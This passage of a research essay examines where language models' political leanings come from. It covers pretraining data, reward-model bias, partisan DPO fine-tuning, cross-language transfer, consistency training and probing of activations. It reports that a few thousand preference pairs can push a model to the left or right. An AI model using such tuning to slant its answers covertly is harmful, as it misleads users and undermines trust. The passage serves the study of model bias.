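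All of OLMo 3's checkpoints were trained on one corpus, so comparing them can't show whether different text would have produced different directions. Tam's comparison of Llama's base and chat models has the same limit, because the two share their pretraining. The study of political neurons compared activations in left-trained and right-trained models, but those models differed in later training on single topics.

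| Study | What differed in the pretraining data | Political stance? | Activations compared across data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Partisan news and Reddit posts | Yes | No |
| Waight and colleagues | Scripted news, other state news or web text | Yes | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI | No: AI behaviour | No |
| Yahia and colleagues | 25 mixtures of sources | No: stereotypes | No |
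| Li, Chen and colleagues | 0% to 25% toxic posts | No: toxicity | Yes |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Nothing: checkpoints from one run | No: character traits | Not applicable |

No published experiment seems to have changed the balance of political text in pretraining and then compared what the models encoded. There is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers, but whether it also changes what the model encodes is an open question.

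### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs models that differ only in how much of their pretraining text supports each side. Researchers could choose a dozen policies, including the city-centre charge, and write pairs of documents about each one that match in length, style and tone but take opposite positions. They would add the same number of documents to every corpus, spread evenly through pretraining, and vary the share that favours the policy from 10% to 90%.

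They should assign these shares at random, so that one model is trained mostly on support for the charge and opposition to rent control, while another is trained on the reverse. A general lean to the left or right could explain the correlation between corpora and models that Ceron and colleagues found, but it couldn't explain the results of this experiment. Training several models on each mixture would show how much the results vary by chance.

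After training, the researchers would measure each model's default stance with many neutral prompts. They would also record its activations after three kinds of opening, in which a supporter of the charge, an opponent or an unnamed person is about to speak. In each model, a probe trained on supporters and opponents provides two measures. Its AUC on new examples shows how clearly the model separates the sides. The average probe scores for supporters (s), opponents (o) and unnamed speakers (n) show which side the model assumes:

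position = (n − o) / (s − o)

The position measures where the model represents an unnamed speaker on a scale from opponent (0) to supporter (1). If supporters average 2, opponents −2 and unnamed speakers 1, the position is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. Researchers should compare these measures across models instead of applying one model's probe to another, because separately trained models can encode the same property along different directions.

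| As the share of supportive text rises | What the data changed |
|---|---|
| The position rises and the AUC stays the same | Which side the model assumes by default |
| The AUC is lowest when either side is rare | How clearly the model distinguishes the sides |
| Only the answers change | Something these measures miss, such as how later layers use the encoding |

If the position moved, the researchers would still have to test whether the probe's direction affects the answers. They would do this by steering the models along that direction, with random pushes as a control.

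Such an experiment might not need a large model. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each of their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens in under 12 hours, using 16 processors. A run of that size could be enough if political directions form as early as the ones Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced, although a model that small may answer policy questions poorly. Probing the four models that Tice and colleagues have released would be a simpler first step. It would show whether stories about AI changed how the models encode good and bad behaviour or only which of the two they choose.

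The researchers would also need to repeat every measurement after giving all the models the same post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the partisan leaning of three model families mainly to post-training, so a difference created in pretraining might not appear in the assistant people use.

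## How much does post-training change?

A lean acquired in pretraining reaches users only if it survives post-training, which often has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example dialogues and becomes more likely to answer as they do. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual rule for turning two scores into the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

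P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Adding a lean, strengthening it or hiding it

The standard method also penalises the assistant for straying too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training aims for:

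new probability = old probability × e^(β·r) / Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and a model has three possible answers to a question about the city-centre charge.

| What the reward favours | Supports the charge | Opposes it | Balanced | Odds of support over opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, by 1 point (no lean before) | 30% → 54% | 30% → 20% | 40% → 26% | 1 → 2.7 |
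| Support, by 1 point (some lean before) | 40% → 64% | 20% → 12% | 40% → 24% | 2 → 5.4 |
| Balance, by 3 points (some lean before) | 40% → 5% | 20% → 2% | 40% → 93% | 2 → 2 |

The first reward adds a lean, the second strengthens an existing one, and the third trains the model not to express its lean. After the third, the model takes a side in only 7% of answers, but on a questionnaire that rules out balanced answers, it would still support the charge twice as often as it opposed it.

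Example dialogues can have the same three effects, depending on whether they argue for one side or survey both. Ceron and colleagues found more than four left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's post-training data.

### Base models and their assistants

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places three base models and their post-trained versions on a scale built from US voters' survey answers. The base models were near the centre and the post-trained versions were near strong Democrats. On the 2022 survey, Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left and Llama moved 1.0 points.

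The base models' central position is hard to interpret. They gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, but a model that could barely do the task would produce similar results. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found large differences between base and post-trained models, but notes that prompting may be a poor way to test a model never trained to answer prompts. Rozado found a mild left lean in base models' longer texts that mostly disappeared on questionnaires, which suggests that post-training partly strengthens a lean or makes it measurable.

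Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, dealt with part of this problem by checking that models actually chose between the options. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's stray military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably. Their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer. The baseline is equal treatment of the two countries.

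The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B showed no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Both versions put almost all their probability on the two permitted answers, so the base model's neutral result isn't due to a failure to answer. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. With only seven families, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

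The preference was also weaker outside the multiple-choice format. When Qwen first explained its reasoning in a sentence or two, it chose China and the other country about equally often, although its probabilities still tilted towards China. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell whether post-training installs such preferences or makes existing ones detectable by the test, or whether any developer intended them.

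Social stereotypes seem to have a different history, since Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 acquired most of them early in pretraining.

### What reward models prefer

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence that reward models could be a source of the left lean. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and scored them with three open reward models trained on human preferences. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data and methods.

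Human ratings can carry the raters' opinions, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models on data with right and wrong answers. They used four datasets: one on science, one of claims checked against Wikipedia, one of questions designed to elicit false answers, and one of basic facts written by language models. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset. Left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations.

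The researchers tested two explanations for the lean. One was political content in the datasets, but this was rare (about 2% of one and under 1% of the others), and the lean remained after they removed it. The other was wording. A reward model might penalise negations, for example, if they were more common in both false answers and right-leaning statements. A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the basic facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets.

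If the left-leaning statements are more accurate, that might explain part of the lean on climate change, where some political claims conflict with established science. This explanation fits the other topics less well. In the reward models trained on facts, the lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Another explanation, which Fulay suggested in Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, is that the models already associate truth with one side's politics and that training on facts brings this out. This is plausible because the Pile, Pythia's pretraining corpus, leans left on all eight issues that Ceron and colleagues scored. But GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for the left, which would make any reward model that values good writing seem to lean left. Training the same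 models on the same facts with the true and false labels shuffled would help separate these possibilities. If the lean remained, learning to prefer the truth could not be its cause.

Christian and colleagues later showed that reward models can inherit values from the models they are built on. They compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The pretrained models' probabilities differed in the same way. Compared with Llama, Gemma favored words about relationships over words about individual achievement.

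When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data, the gap between them narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to close. Even with that much data, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained. These values aren't positions on a left–right scale, so the study shows how a political lean could pass from pretraining into a reward model but doesn't establish that this happens.

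Elle's results seem to contradict the left lean. Elle had seven reward models score the answer options to US opinion-survey questions, then converted the scores into shares to compare with people's answers. The models best matched Americans from the South and those with less formal education. Two of the seven, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test.

Fulay and colleagues measured which side scores higher, while Elle measured how closely the spread of answers matches a group's. A reward model that gave the options nearly equal scores would produce a nearly even spread, so it would resemble whichever group was most divided, even if it scored the left-leaning option slightly higher every time.

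### Training a model to take a side

Developers could give a model a political leaning with very little data. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B towards the right with material based on Truth Social posts and towards the left with material based on Reddit. For the DPO versions, a larger Llama model wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each request, giving 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left. The models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and on a 0-to-20 scale that GPT-4 scored.

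The GPT-4 evaluation used only five prompts, two of them identical, about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. A model could learn to call itself a conservative without changing what it writes about housing. A more informative result is that training on unstructured text worked less well than training on requests and answers. This suggests that a model has to learn how its assistant character answers, as well as what partisans write.

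Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes a right-leaning version of a commercial OpenAI model, made by fine-tuning the model on 6.8 million tokens, about a millionth of the size of OLMo 3's main pretraining mix. Similar training produced a left-leaning version and one closer to neutral. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can also teach models to distinguish several ideologies, and that adding explicit prompts afterwards helps only slightly.

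These small datasets probably worked because the models had already learned both sides' arguments in pretraining. If so, post-training only had to change which side their output supported.

### One language or all of them?

If a model stored a separate stance for each language, training it in English would not change its answers in other languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, using the voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They found few differences between the languages in six models that answered consistently enough to compare.

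They then used DPO to train Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B towards the left or the right, with 20,000 examples for each side drawn from English-language party manifestos. Opinions shifted in all five languages. Afterwards, Phi's opinions did not differ significantly between languages, and Llama's differed significantly only on welfare. The rightward shifts were larger because both models started on the left of the researchers' scale.

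The change therefore isn't tied to English words. It could lie in a representation of politics that the languages share, or in a shared rule about which statements to agree with, but Weeber and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. When they asked the models to write opinionated summaries instead of agreeing or disagreeing with statements, almost all still leaned left, including those trained towards the right, though those leaned less. Training on short answers had only partly carried over to longer writing.

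The result may not hold for more distant languages or for other models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* covers 14 languages and finds systematic differences between them, with the most libertarian-left answers in English.

### Training a model to be even-handed

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets neutrality goals. Anthropic publishes an instruction on even-handedness that it gives Claude at the start of conversations. By contrast, Tam cites a report that xAI deliberately gave Grok a distinctive editorial voice.

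An instruction and further training can have different effects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared answers on 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scored whether the two answers used similar rhetoric and whether each was helpful. An instruction from Anthropic raised Claude's score for consistent rhetoric but lowered its helpfulness score by about the same amount.

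Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for consistent rhetoric and helpfulness. Its consistency score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than those of any commercial model they tested. During training, they measured balance against the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini wrote a milder answer for one side, the model would learn an off-centre version of balance.

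The training had a clearer effect on how the model treated the two sides than on which policies it preferred when it had to choose. Phan and colleagues describe these preferences as more centrist, but also as staying within the same range as before.

US federal rules also concern what developers put into a model. The July 2025 executive order led the White House budget office (OMB) to issue the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies so that language model contracts require compliance with the unbiased AI principles and staff can report violations. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It isn't binding for national security systems, but encourages compliance there too, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against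 "woke" AI* (2025). The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) brought the principles to the department's contracting officers in May.

According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, developers must not intentionally encode political judgments in a model unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Because the rule is about intent, it would cover a model like Rozado's right-leaning one but might not cover a lean that emerged from training on scientific facts. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may also ask vendors about their pre-training and post-training. Those details could help show where a lean came from, which Bladon and Bent couldn't determine from the models alone.

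### A changed representation or a changed rule?

Tam compared the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model tended to write in whatever voice an opening suggested. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil liberties group. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that abortion access is a right. The chat model instead described the organisations and listed arguments. Across 84 openings, the partisan scores had a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model.

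This only partly supports Tam's conclusion that post-training disconnected the partisan structure without removing it. Tam trained the probe only on the chat model and acknowledges that the probe's scores may not measure partisanship in the base model. A narrower range of scores along one model's direction doesn't show that both models encode the parties in the same way.

Some activations clearly changed. Of the 64 learned components active on a typical opening, only 18 were the same in both models. Five components associated with partisan policy arguments were sometimes active in the base model and never in the chat model. Post-training may have altered the representation, or the chat model may have been about to produce a different kind of answer. Formatting could also contribute. If the chat model received the openings as user messages, the last token of its input would be a marker rather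 than a word of the opening.

Overall, the evidence favours the view that post-training changes a rule, if the rule includes which side a model takes by default as well as when it takes one. Base models can already write for either side, and a few thousand examples can change which side a model takes. Pradhan and colleagues could also read a model's side from its activations when its advice mostly didn't show it. Qwen's new preference for China is the best evidence that post-training can add a stance, but it could also be a new default among positions the base model could already express.

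This judgment could change if researchers trained one probe on the base model and another on the chat model, using the same political texts in the same format, then tested each probe on the other model. If both probes still worked, most of the encoding would have survived post-training. If each probe worked only on its own model, post-training would have reorganised the encoding, even if both models distinguished the parties equally well.
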